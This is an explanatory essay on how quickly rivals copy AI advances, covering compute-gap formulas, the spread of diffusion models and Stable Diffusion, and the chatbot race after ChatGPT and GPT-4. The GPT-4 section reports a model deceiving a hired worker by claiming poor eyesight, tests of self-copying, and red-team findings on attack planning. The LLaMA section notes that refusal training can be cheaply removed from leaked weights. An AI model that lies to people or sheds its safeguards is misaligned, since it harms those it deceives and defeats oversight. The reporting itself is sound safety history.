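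| Yearly fall in compute needed, from software alone | Wait with a tenth of the leader's chips | Wait with a tenth of the leader's money |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 40 months | 25 months |
| 3-fold (Ho's 2024 estimate) | 25 months | 18 months |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 12 months | 10 months |
| 20-fold (MIRI's overall guess) | 9 months | 8 months |
| 50-fold (high end of Epoch AI's range) | 7 months | 6 months |

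The last column assumes that chips keep improving by 49 per cent a year.

There is some reason to doubt the high estimates. Researchers usually pick a level of performance, find models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a trend line. They often have only a handful of models to work with, and few companies reveal how much compute they used. Ho mentions one such trend line that implied a 30,000-fold improvement a year. Developers can also tune a model to do well on the tests, which makes progress look faster than it is.

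Actual training bills give lower figures. Steven Byrnes, the safety researcher who expects a new paradigm to arrive with little warning, notes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, a program called nanochat trained a model for $73 that matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. The cost fell about 600-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year, including the effect of cheaper chips. Byrnes guesses that better data contributed a factor of eight, cheaper hardware six, better learning algorithms five, and fitting the program to the hardware 2.5.

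The sevenfold fall from GPT-3 to OPT-175B is also about 2.6-fold a year. But Meta trained its copy much as OpenAI had trained the original. In March 2022, DeepMind showed that a smaller model trained on more text would do as well with about a third of the compute. Had Meta used this approach, the fall would have been 21-fold in two years, or 4.6-fold a year. At rates between 2.5-fold and 4.6-fold a year, a rival with a tenth of the money would wait about one and a half to two and a half years.

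The formula does not apply to the falling price of using AI. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the price of running a language model of a given quality falls between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year. Putting 1,000 into the formula would give a meaningless result, a wait of only four months for a tenfold gap. Byrnes argues that running costs fall mainly because companies train small, cheap models on the outputs of large ones, a technique called distillation. Companies can do this only after someone has paid for the large model.

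The formula also assumes that the rival's budget never grows. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth in training compute at the frontier at fivefold a year since 2020. If the rival's own compute grows *s*-fold a year, the wait becomes

*t* = ln *k* / (ln *g* + ln *s*)

If a rival has a tenth of the leader's computing power, and software improvements triple what a given amount of computing can do each year, the rival needs about 25 months to match the leader's current model. If the rival also expands its computing power as fast as the frontier does, the wait drops to 10 months, though it will still be as far behind the leader's newest model as before.

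Some breakthroughs may also favour the leader because they help more in larger training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with the recurrent networks that came before them. Transformers were 6.3 times as efficient in a training run of 10<sup>15</sup> operations and 26 times as efficient in one of 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. If most improvements work like this, a poor developer gains less from them than a rich one, and some of the apparent steady progress in software comes from larger training runs. But the experiments were far smaller than real training runs, so the conclusion depends on extending the trend a very long way.

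### Computing power and company secrets

A rival that has the money may still lack the leader's unpublished tricks. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much such tricks are worth. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and compared their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. For each model they split the score into four parts:

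ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = scale + period + company + remainder

Here *y* is the share of questions the model answered correctly, corrected for guessing. The scale term depends on training compute. The period term captures improvements that every developer shared by that date, the company term captures a developer's usual advantage over others, and the remainder is what was specific to that model.

A tenfold increase in compute added 0.79 to the left-hand side, and the passage of time from the first period to the last added 0.69. Shared progress therefore had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10<sup>0.69/0.79</sup>, or about 7.5. The middles of those periods are 18 to 20 months apart, so this is equivalent to multiplying compute by between three and four each year, close to Ho's older estimate.

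At the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance. The best model at the end of the period used almost 5,000 times as much compute as the best at the start. Secrets mattered more for smaller models, where some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others. Even two models from the same company could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 40.

These results suggest that a frontier company's secrets would not keep a rival with equal computing behind for long. But the evidence is weakest for the companies with the most secrets to protect. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training compute, so Mertens and colleagues had to use outside estimates, and the uncertainty about each company's advantage is almost as large as the advantage itself. The researchers also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

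More importantly for a new paradigm, all 809 models were language models, so the comparison shows how much a trick helps developers who already share the same basic method, but not how much the method itself would help a company that had it alone. Extending Gundlach's results to a training run a third the size of GPT-3's gives the transformer and later improvements a combined advantage of more than 20,000-fold over the older networks. If a new paradigm had an advantage anywhere near that, ten times the chips would do little for a rival that did not know the idea.

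### The tenfold gap today

Computing budgets are now far larger than GPT-3's. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

In April 2026 Epoch AI examined whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing could compete at the frontier. These companies could invent better methods faster than the leaders, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each approach would close the gap only if it helped these companies more than it helped the leaders.

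Ho, who wrote the analysis, doubts that poorer companies can out-invent the leaders. Having less computing pushes them to use it efficiently, and a risky idea that fails costs less on a small training run. But developers use most of their computing for experiments, so richer companies can test more ideas, and they also pay researchers more. Copying helps poorer companies, though richer ones can copy too. Even a rival that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it. Distillation seems to help poorer companies most, perhaps cutting the computing they need several-fold, though Ho thinks the saving is probably less than tenfold.

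The poorer companies catch up quickly on any fixed capability, even if Ho is right that they probably cannot compete at the frontier. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several tests. Developers still needed far more than one card to train these models.

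Governments can widen the gap deliberately. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia made a weaker chip, the H20, to sell there. By Epoch AI's figures, a dollar spent on H20s in early 2025 bought about a third as much peak performance as a dollar spent on H100s. In the formula, cutting a rival's compute to a third adds ln 3 / ln *g* years to its wait, which is one year if software improves threefold a year and less than six months if it improves tenfold.

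Chinese companies can get around the export controls by smuggling chips or renting computing power through the cloud, and in time China may make better chips of its own. Even so, Epoch AI expects the controls, along with China's difficulty expanding its own chip production, to keep the gap between the United States and China from narrowing much for two or three years. The controls don't slow an American rival that has as many chips as the inventor.

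### Only expensive methods are hard to copy

The formula gives no delay when *k* is 1. Several companies can now pay for training at the frontier, and the delay between them depends on how soon a rival learns of the method, takes it seriously and gets it working. This happened at a much smaller scale with GPT-3. DeepMind had the money to copy it from the start but still needed seven months after the paper appeared.

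The cost of training does not protect a model once its weights are out. Cottier estimated that someone with one copy of BLOOM could produce 150 million words a day for about $240 of rented computing. Even the largest plausible use of a model like GPT-3 would cost only about a fifth as much in computing as developing one. Cottier therefore thinks the combination of very expensive training and developers keeping their weights private slowed the spread of GPT-3.

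A new paradigm may not need enough computing to slow copying. AlexNet needed only two graphics cards. Epoch AI estimates that AlphaFold 2, which appeared in the same year as GPT-3, used about 1 per cent as much training compute, and a university laboratory published a weaker copy about seven months after DeepMind's talk. Byrnes expects the next paradigm to need very little computing. If so, its inventor would have to rely on keeping the idea secret, and could not count on export controls or a rival's small budget to slow copying after a leak.

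## 2020–2022: Image diffusion models and Stable Diffusion

An image diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. Researchers published the idea, with code, in 2015. By the spring of 2022, OpenAI and Google each had a model that turned written descriptions into realistic pictures, and both restricted access because they feared misuse. That August, a start-up called Stability AI released a similar model for free, less than five months after OpenAI announced its own.

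### How an image diffusion model works

The standard recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. They took a training picture *x*<sub>0</sub>, scaled its numbers to lie between −1 and 1, and defined 1,000 steps that each add a little random noise, until almost nothing of the picture is left. A formula gives the result after any number of steps *t* directly:

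*x<sub>t</sub>* = √*a<sub>t</sub>* × *x*<sub>0</sub> + √(1 − *a<sub>t</sub>*) × *ε*

Here *ε* is a grid of random numbers the size of the picture, and *a<sub>t</sub>* falls from almost 1 to almost 0. With the settings Ho and colleagues chose, the picture's multiplier √*a<sub>t</sub>* is 0.95 after 100 steps, 0.28 after 500 and 0.006 after all 1,000.

The network sees the noisy picture and the step number, and guesses the noise. Training reduces the average of

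loss = ‖*ε* − *ε<sub>θ</sub>*(*x<sub>t</sub>*, *t*)‖²

over random pictures, steps and noise. The network's guess is *ε<sub>θ</sub>*, and the bars and the square mean that the computer squares the error at each point and adds up the results. Suppose a point in the picture has the value 0.5 and the noise there is 1.2. After 500 steps the network sees 0.28 × 0.5 + 0.96 × 1.2, or about 1.29. If it guesses that the noise was 1.1, that point adds 0.01 to the loss.

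To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise at step 1,000 and works backwards. At each step the network estimates the noise, and the program subtracts a small part of that estimate (about 1 per cent around step 500) and adds a little fresh noise. Subtracting the whole estimate at once would magnify errors. In the example, the estimate of 1.1 would give the point a value of 0.84 instead of 0.5. Small steps allow the network to revise its estimate as the picture becomes clearer.

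A caption can steer the process. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, describe how Google's model, Imagen, does this. The network guesses the noise once with the caption and once without, and the program combines the two guesses:

guess = *w* × (guess with caption) + (1 − *w*) × (guess without)

A *w* above 1 exaggerates the difference the caption makes. If the guesses are 0.5 with the caption and 0.4 without it, a *w* of 3 gives 0.7. Pictures then fit their captions better, but a high *w* also makes the colours garish, because values go outside the range found in real pictures. Google's team reduced the problem by shrinking those values back into range at every step.

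### From a physics idea to the best image generator

The idea behind diffusion models came from statistical physics. In *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*, Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2015) proposed slowly destroying the structure in data and training a model to restore it. They tested the method on handwritten digits and small photographs, and released their code. Four years later, Song and Ermon (2019) used several levels of noise in a related method, described in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*. On three standard image datasets, their samples were about as good as those from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which then produced the best images. A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other, one to generate images and the other to distinguish them from real ones.

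In June 2020, Ho and colleagues showed that the two approaches were closely connected and found that the simple loss above gave the best pictures. As far as they knew, nobody had previously shown that a diffusion model could make high-quality images. So the idea had been public for five years before anyone had strong evidence that it was worth copying.

OpenAI improved on it in less than a year. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) suggested that GANs were ahead partly because researchers had spent years refining their architectures, and partly because GANs could trade some variety for realism. Dhariwal and Nichol improved the diffusion network's architecture and added a way to make the same trade. On ImageNet pictures 256 pixels wide, their model achieved an FID of 4.59, against 6.95 for the best GAN. FID compares the statistics of generated and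 real pictures, and lower is better. OpenAI released this code too.

### Why compressing pictures cut the cost

Training OpenAI's model took the equivalent of 962 days on a single Nvidia V100 chip, whereas the GAN had taken 128 to 256 days. These figures come from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), by Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues. They worked mainly at a university in Munich and wanted researchers with less computing power to be able to use the method.

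Much of the data in a digital photograph describes detail too fine for people to notice, but an ordinary diffusion model has to process every pixel at every step. Rombach and colleagues first trained a separate network to compress pictures and restore them with almost no visible loss. They then trained the diffusion model on the compressed versions, which they called latents. A picture of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers. In their text-to-image model, the compressed version has 4,096, or 48 times fewer. The program turns the result back into a full picture only after the last denoising step.

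Shrinking each side of the picture by a factor of 4 to 16 worked well. Less compression made training slow, and with more, the model lost details it could not recover.

On ImageNet, the best latent diffusion model took 271 V100-days to train and had an FID score of 3.60 (lower is better). OpenAI's full-size model scored 4.59 and took more than three times as much computing. Another OpenAI design, which made small pictures and enlarged them, scored 3.85 and took 349 V100-days. The latent model also made pictures nearly six times as fast as OpenAI's full-size model when both used 250 steps. This speed mattered for spread because people who download a model have to run it on their own machines.

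### Two companies restrict access

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and described its design in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022). At first only about 200 artists, researchers and other trusted people could use it. On 18 May, OpenAI began admitting up to 1,000 people a week from a waiting list. Jang (2022) explained in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that OpenAI wanted to improve its safety system while it admitted more users. OpenAI had asked early users not to share realistic pictures that included faces.

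By then users had made over 3 million pictures. OpenAI's system had flagged fewer than 0.05 per cent of those that people downloaded or shared publicly, and human reviewers confirmed about 30 per cent of the flagged pictures as violations, so confirmed violations made up at most 15 in 100,000 of the downloaded or shared pictures. But OpenAI had picked many of these users and could close their accounts, so the low rate is weak evidence of how strangers would behave with a model on their own computers.

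In May 2022, OpenAI was admitting 1,000 people a week to DALL·E, a rate at which it would have needed 19 years to admit a million. On 20 July, it started inviting a million people over the following weeks. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) lists the safeguards it had added in the meantime. The company rejected uploads containing realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures, and it had made its filters against violent, sexual and political content more accurate. It had also removed the most explicit pictures from the training data. A new technique made the people in the pictures more varied when a prompt such as "CEO" didn't specify race or gender. Staff and automated systems watched for misuse, and users who repeatedly tried to break the rules risked suspension, according to Michigan Public (2022).

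Google was stricter with Imagen, which it announced in May 2022 without releasing code or a public demonstration. The Imagen team included Jonathan Ho, who had moved to Google from Berkeley. Saharia and colleagues cited the risks of harassment and misinformation, as well as concerns about their training data. Part of the data came from LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned pictures in which an audit had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. In Google's early tests, Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes.

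People who compared the two models' pictures preferred Imagen's to DALL-E 2's. Google designed the test, so it may have favoured Imagen, but Imagen also had the better FID score, 7.27 against 10.39. Judging by public dates, Google matched OpenAI within only a month or two. Google can't have copied DALL-E 2 in that time, and its team describes the two projects as concurrent.

### Stability AI releases the weights

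Robin Rombach of the Munich group and Patrick Esser, by then at the company Runway, led the work on Stable Diffusion. Both had co-written the latent diffusion paper. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* also credits its own team and two online communities, EleutherAI and LAION. EleutherAI had tried to match GPT-3 but lacked the computing power, and LAION's collection of pictures was one reason Google kept Imagen closed.

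Money was a much smaller obstacle than it had been for GPT-3. Training took 150,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips, according to the technical description in Replicate's *Stable Diffusion*, or about 24 days on the 256 chips the team used. If renting one chip cost $2 to $4 an hour, the training cost $300,000 to $600,000. Cottier estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million. Neither figure includes earlier experiments.

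In the second week of August, Stability AI gave the model to just over a thousand researchers. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) noted that it lacked DALL-E 2's filters against pictures of public figures, and that the plan to release it to everyone was controversial. On 22 August, Stability AI published the code and weights for anyone to use, including commercially. Willison (2022) wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* that "they released the whole thing." The model had fewer than a billion weights and ran on a graphics card with 10 gigabytes of memory, which many people owned for playing games. It came with a classifier to block undesirable pictures, but anyone running the model at home could adjust or remove the classifier.

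| Event | Date | Months after the June 2020 paper | Who could use the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model beats GANs | May 2021 | 11 | Anyone with the skill to run the code |
| Latent diffusion | December 2021 | 18 | Anyone with the skill to run the code |
| DALL-E 2 announced | April 2022 | 22 | About 200 people |
| Imagen announced | May 2022 | 23 | Nobody outside Google |
| Midjourney, from a start-up of the same name, opens to the public | July 2022 | 25 | Anyone, on the company's computers |
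| Stable Diffusion released | August 2022 | 26 | Anyone, on their own computer |
| DALL-E 2 drops its waiting list | September 2022 | 27 | Anyone, on OpenAI's computers |

It took 26 months from Ho's paper for the method to yield a strong text-to-image model with open weights, Stable Diffusion. Rombach and colleagues had already released weaker open-weight models with the latent diffusion paper.

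Stable Diffusion came less than five months after DALL-E 2, but most of the work behind it was older. The Munich group had published its method four months before OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, so the short gap is not evidence of very fast copying. ETCentric called Stable Diffusion similar in function to DALL-E 2, which makes it a rival but doesn't show that it was as good. Even a somewhat weaker model without the filters would have been more useful to someone who wanted to make fake pictures of a politician.

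### What the restrictions achieved

OpenAI used the months before August to make its own service safer, but few of its measures would work on a model running on someone else's computer. Cleaning the training data would work because it changes the weights, but Stability AI would have had to do that before training its own model. Sharing OpenAI's filters would not have helped much, since users could remove them.

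Two students published a full-size copy of GPT-2 about six months into its staged release in 2019. Stable Diffusion came from a company, Stability AI, that could afford to train its own model and stood to gain from releasing it. The company raised $101 million from investors eight weeks after the release, according to TokenizedHQ's *Are you looking for a timeline of all Stable Diffusion release dates?*. Google was still withholding Imagen to prevent misuse, but people who wanted to misuse such a model could now use Stable Diffusion instead.

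Rombach and colleagues, who developed latent diffusion, warned that cheaper image generation would make it easier to spread manipulated pictures, and that deepfakes harmed women in particular. They also thought it was a problem in itself that only a few rich laboratories could afford the technology. Open weights let outsiders examine a model for bias. Google's team acknowledged the value of outside audits but kept Imagen closed.

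OpenAI dropped DALL-E 2's waiting list five weeks after Stable Diffusion came out. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) attributed the decision to better filters and new ways of detecting misuse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI removes DALL-E beta waitlist, tests API* noted that Midjourney and Stable Diffusion were already easier to access. Both the safeguards and the competition probably mattered, though the timing alone can't show how much competition hurried OpenAI. By November, DALL-E had more than 3 million users, who were making over 4 million images a day, and outside developers could build it into their own products.

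Publishing less about DALL-E 2 and Imagen would hardly have delayed Stable Diffusion. Its developers already had latent diffusion, and they had adapted the network design from OpenAI's 2021 paper. To read captions, they used part of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, which OpenAI had released when it announced the first DALL-E in January 2021. A much longer delay would have required secrecy starting in 2020 or 2021. Ho's models were then generating images of churches, bedrooms and faces, and few people would have seen a reason to keep them secret.

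## 2022–2024: Rival chat assistants after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free preview on a website on 30 November 2022. Within a year, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Baidu and several start-ups followed with assistants or models. Google and Anthropic already had comparable chatbots when ChatGPT appeared, so the first few months mainly show how long they took to release one, rather than how long copying takes. Rivals took much longer to match GPT-4, a stronger model that OpenAI had already trained when it released ChatGPT.

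### What was new in ChatGPT

A model trained only to predict the next word is an unreliable assistant. If someone types a question, it may carry on with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. OpenAI's answer was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, which had come out in January 2022. ChatGPT used the same method, as OpenAI (2022) explained on launch day. People wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI fine-tuned a model from its GPT-3.5 series on them. People then ranked several answers to the same message from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. The usual rule for turning two scores into a prediction is

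chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

If the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1, it predicts that 73 per cent of people would prefer A. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's rankings. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher. ChatGPT's reward therefore came from a network trained to imitate human judges, rather than from a game, as it did for DeepMind's Atari program.

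OpenAI listed several weaknesses of such a reward. The judges preferred long answers, so ChatGPT was wordy. Nothing in this stage of training checked whether an answer was true, and training the model to be more cautious made it refuse questions it could have answered correctly.

Rivals already knew the method behind ChatGPT. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* noted at the launch that DeepMind had recently introduced Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback that could also look things up online. Google had LaMDA, which one of its engineers had declared sentient that summer, and Anthropic had Claude. OpenAI added a free chat window, and hardly anyone at the company expected much of it. The Atlantic, quoted by Willison, reported that some employees bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT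 had a million users within five days. Many staff, including some who worked on safety, hadn't noticed the launch.

Most breakthroughs show rivals that something can be built. ChatGPT showed them that people wanted something they had already built.

### Why Google was slower to release than to build

At a staff meeting in December 2022, a Google employee asked whether the company had missed an opportunity with LaMDA. Entrepreneur reports that Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, answered that the company had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the risk to its reputation. Three years later, in *Google Origins and AI Futures*, Google co-founder Sergey Brin (2025) told a Stanford audience that the company had underinvested in the transformer after inventing it and was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things".

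Google also had a commercial worry, because it earned its money from advertisements beside search results. Grant and Metz quote the objection that someone who gets a perfect answer has no reason to click on an ad. OpenAI did not have this worry because it had no search business.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told an interviewer in 2025 that Google would probably have launched a chatbot "maybe a few months down the line" but that it still had too many problems (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). Pichai has an interest in saying so, but the problems were real. In February 2023 an advertisement for Google's new chatbot, Bard, contained a mistake about a space telescope, and the company lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. Goldman recalls that Google's AI search summaries later advised people to eat glue and rocks.

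After ChatGPT, Google treated delay as the greater risk. Managers declared a "code red", and Pichai reassigned teams from research and Trust and Safety, which handles misuse, to help develop and release new AI products before a conference in May. Quartz reports that one group had 100 days to build a competitor and instructions to aim for "quality over speed, but fast". Bard opened to the public 111 days after ChatGPT. If Google really had been a few months from launching anyway, the code red affected the launch date less than the number of faults the company would accept.

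### The first year of competition

| Date | Release | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft's Bing Chat | Testers from a waiting list |
| 24 February | Meta's LLaMA models | Approved researchers, until a leak a week later |
| 13 March | Stanford's Alpaca | Anyone, through a demonstration website |
| 14 March | OpenAI's GPT-4 | ChatGPT subscribers paying $20 a month |
| 14 March | Anthropic's Claude | Businesses that applied |
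| 16 March | Baidu's Ernie Bot | Invited testers, then the Chinese public from 31 August |
| 21 March | Google's Bard | People on a waiting list in the US and Britain |
| 30 March | Vicuna, from a group of American universities | Anyone, with weights from early April |
| 18 July | Meta's Llama 2 | Anyone who accepted its licence, including most companies |
| 4 November | Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI | Selected users of X |

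Bing Chat was the first big rival product, but it ran on OpenAI's technology. Fortune (2023) reported that Google had announced Bard a day earlier, though only as a test. Claude and Bard were the first independent assistants that outsiders could use, arriving about three and a half months after ChatGPT.

OpenAI had no lead with ChatGPT if we measure by when rivals had a similar system working. Anthropic had Claude running by the summer of 2022 and DeepMind had Sparrow by September, both before ChatGPT's release in November. An inventor relying on the three-and-a-half-month lead in public release would have been relying on its rivals' caution, which disappeared as soon as they saw how popular ChatGPT was.

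### The LLaMA leak and a $600 assistant

Meta gave the weights of LLaMA, a family of four language models, only to approved researchers, as it had with OPT-175B. The second smallest, with 13 billion weights, beat GPT-3 on most tests. About a week after the announcement, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan.

LLaMA predicted text but did not follow instructions. Five Stanford students and their supervisors trained a version that did, called Alpaca. They gave one of OpenAI's models 175 human-written instructions and answers, and had it produce 52,000 more in the same style for less than $500. They then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model on these examples, which took three hours on eight chips and cost less than $100. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and it later became the subject of a serious dispute between companies. In a blind comparison,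 the students preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and those of OpenAI's model 89 times. Vicuna's developers trained their model on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, and spent about $300 on training.

These prices leave out the largest expense, which was training the earlier models that the work relied on. Meta had used about 82,000 chip-hours to train the smallest LLaMA, which would cost $160,000 to $330,000 at $2 to $4 an hour, and OpenAI had paid for the model that wrote the examples. The evaluations were also generous. Alpaca's developers judged its answers themselves, and Vicuna's team had GPT-4 mark the answers. Stanford took Alpaca's website down after about a week, citing the cost of running it and the model's false statements.

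Even so, the leak limited what refusal training could achieve. OpenAI had used the same fine-tuning process to make ChatGPT helpful and to teach it to refuse harmful requests. Anyone with LLaMA's weights could now spend a few hundred dollars to fine-tune the model to be helpful without training it to refuse.

### How long rivals took to match GPT-4

GPT-4 was a larger advance than ChatGPT. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, compared with 70.0 per cent for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 scored 92.0 per cent on school mathematics problems, up from 57.1, and 67.0 per cent on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, up from 48.1. A quarter of the HumanEval tasks were in GPT-4's training data, but excluding them lowered its score by only about 1.5 points.

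For most of 2023, rivals were catching up with GPT-3.5. In July, the largest version of Llama 2 scored 68.9 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. This was almost the same as GPT-3.5, though Llama 2 was far behind on programming. On MMLU, then, a downloadable model had caught up about a year and a half after OpenAI finished training GPT-3.5. In November, Grok scored 63 per cent on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, which was close to GPT-4's score. Its 73 per cent on MMLU was well behind GPT-4.

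Google announced Gemini on 6 December 2023 and reported that its largest version, Ultra, scored 90.0 per cent on the MMLU benchmark, compared with 86.4 for GPT-4. But Google had let the model work through each question 32 times before settling on an answer. With the simpler procedure that OpenAI had used, Ultra scored 83.7. Google released Ultra to the public in February 2024. A month later Anthropic released Claude 3, whose largest version scored 86.8 per cent with the simpler procedure. In *Inside Anthropic*, a profile for TIME, Perrigo calls it by some measures the most capable system available at the time. By the end of March it had also taken first place from GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. OpenAI had improved GPT-4 since its release, so a rival had probably matched the original version somewhat earlier.

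| | Since GPT-4's release | Since GPT-4 finished training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra announced | 9 months | 16 months |
| Gemini Ultra released | 11 months | 18 months |
| Claude 3 released | 12 months | 19 months |

Going by public dates, rivals therefore took about a year to match GPT-4, though the actual time was up to a year and a half. The equivalent figure for ChatGPT was three and a half months. Much of the difference is probably because GPT-4 was expensive to train and OpenAI did not publish its size or training method.

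### Anthropic holds back Claude

Anthropic finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022, when the company was about a year old and had roughly 50 people. Its founders had left OpenAI partly over questions of trust. According to Perrigo, staff were in awe of the chatbot, but Dario Amodei was so worried about releasing it that he chose more internal safety testing instead. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

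Amodei's stated reason for holding Claude back was competition between developers, more than anything Claude might do. He said on a podcast in February 2026 that a release might "kick off an arms race and not give us enough time" to build such systems safely, as NDTV reports. He described the decision as a "one-time overhang", a moment when Anthropic had an edge it chose not to use. In Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), he calls the decision "very commercially expensive", and Perrigo puts the likely cost in billions of dollars.

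On the unfavourable reading, Anthropic's sacrifice achieved nothing, because the race began anyway and a company less interested in caution shaped it and won the users. Holding Claude back may not have slowed OpenAI either. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that rumours of a chatbot at Anthropic had helped push OpenAI's leaders into launching ChatGPT. Amodei says that a couple of other companies could see how powerful the models were, so Anthropic could never have kept chat assistants off the market.

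On a favourable reading, Anthropic's late entry to the market delayed the start of the race by some months and gave the company credibility with people who worry about AI safety. Anthropic also recovered its influence. By 2024 it had raised more than $7 billion, employed about 500 people and had a model at the frontier, though much of that money came from the investment boom that ChatGPT started.

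The delay gained at most about three months, and only if a start-up's chatbot would have attracted as much attention as ChatGPT did, which nobody can know. Outsiders could not use those months to prepare, because they did not know about Claude. Amodei told Perrigo, "I suspect it was the right thing to do," but added that it was "not totally clear-cut". That assessment seems fair. Both the loss of influence and the benefit were smaller than they looked in 2023.

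### OpenAI's seven months with GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, more than three months before it released ChatGPT on a weaker model, but did not announce it until 14 March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* says that the company spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements, partly because it feared that a race would lower safety standards.

Starting in August, more than 50 outside experts tried to make GPT-4 misbehave. An early version gave advice on planning attacks and finding illegal goods. One tester connected the model to a search tool for scientific papers, a molecule database and a chemical supplier's catalogue, and used it to find a purchasable substitute for a leukaemia drug. A malicious user might look for substitutes for a dangerous compound in the same way.

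The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers and acquire money, and found that it could not. In one exercise, though, GPT-4 messaged a worker hired online for help with a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked if it was a robot, it falsely replied that it had poor eyesight. The centre could not fine-tune the models it tested, and it never got the final version, which was better at solving problems. Seven months were evidently not enough to complete this test on the version OpenAI released.

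OpenAI trained GPT-4 to refuse harmful requests and built classifiers to detect misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-4* (2023) reports that the model was 82 per cent less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests for forbidden content and 40 per cent more likely to give factual answers. These figures come from OpenAI's own tests, and the system card describes the safeguards as limited and in some cases brittle. GPT-4 still invented facts, and Fortune (2023) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling it "still flawed, still limited". So in half a year OpenAI greatly reduced known problems but did not permanently solve any of them.

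OpenAI's wait before releasing GPT-4 did less to prevent a race. The company asked forecasters with good track records what would reduce the pressure on other developers to speed up, and they recommended delaying a further six months and launching more quietly. OpenAI went ahead without the extra six months, and its release of ChatGPT had already alarmed Google. In its analysis, OpenAI expected GPT-4's main international effect to be greater demand for competing products in other countries. Baidu presented Ernie Bot two days after GPT-4's launch.

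GPT-4 left the laboratory before those seven months were over. According to The AI Report's *Retrospective*, Microsoft confirmed on launch day that Bing Chat had been running on GPT-4, so testers had already been using it for five weeks. Some testers got it to threaten them or declare its love for them, and Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five questions. It is unclear how much of OpenAI's safety training the Bing version had received. But if a close partner could release the model in that state, an inventor should not assume that unfriendly rivals would wait for the inventor's safety techniques.

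In the 2026 LessWrong post *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck and Anders doubt that OpenAI could wait that long now. They think companies release models soon after testing them because competitors are so close behind. The one exception they mention is Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company withheld from general release, though it published the test results a month after staff began using the model.

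## 2024–2026: Reasoning models and the gap between labs today

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely used reasoning model. A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in writing, often at great length, before it answers. OpenAI did not publish how it had trained o1. Several rivals could afford to train a similar model, so the time they took mostly shows how long OpenAI's secrecy delayed them.

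### How a model learns to reason

A language model does about the same amount of computation for each word it writes, so it can do very little if it must answer a hard arithmetic problem immediately. If it writes down intermediate results first, it can use them in later steps, as a person does with scrap paper. But a model that has only learned to imitate text tends to make a mistake early in its working and continue without correcting it.

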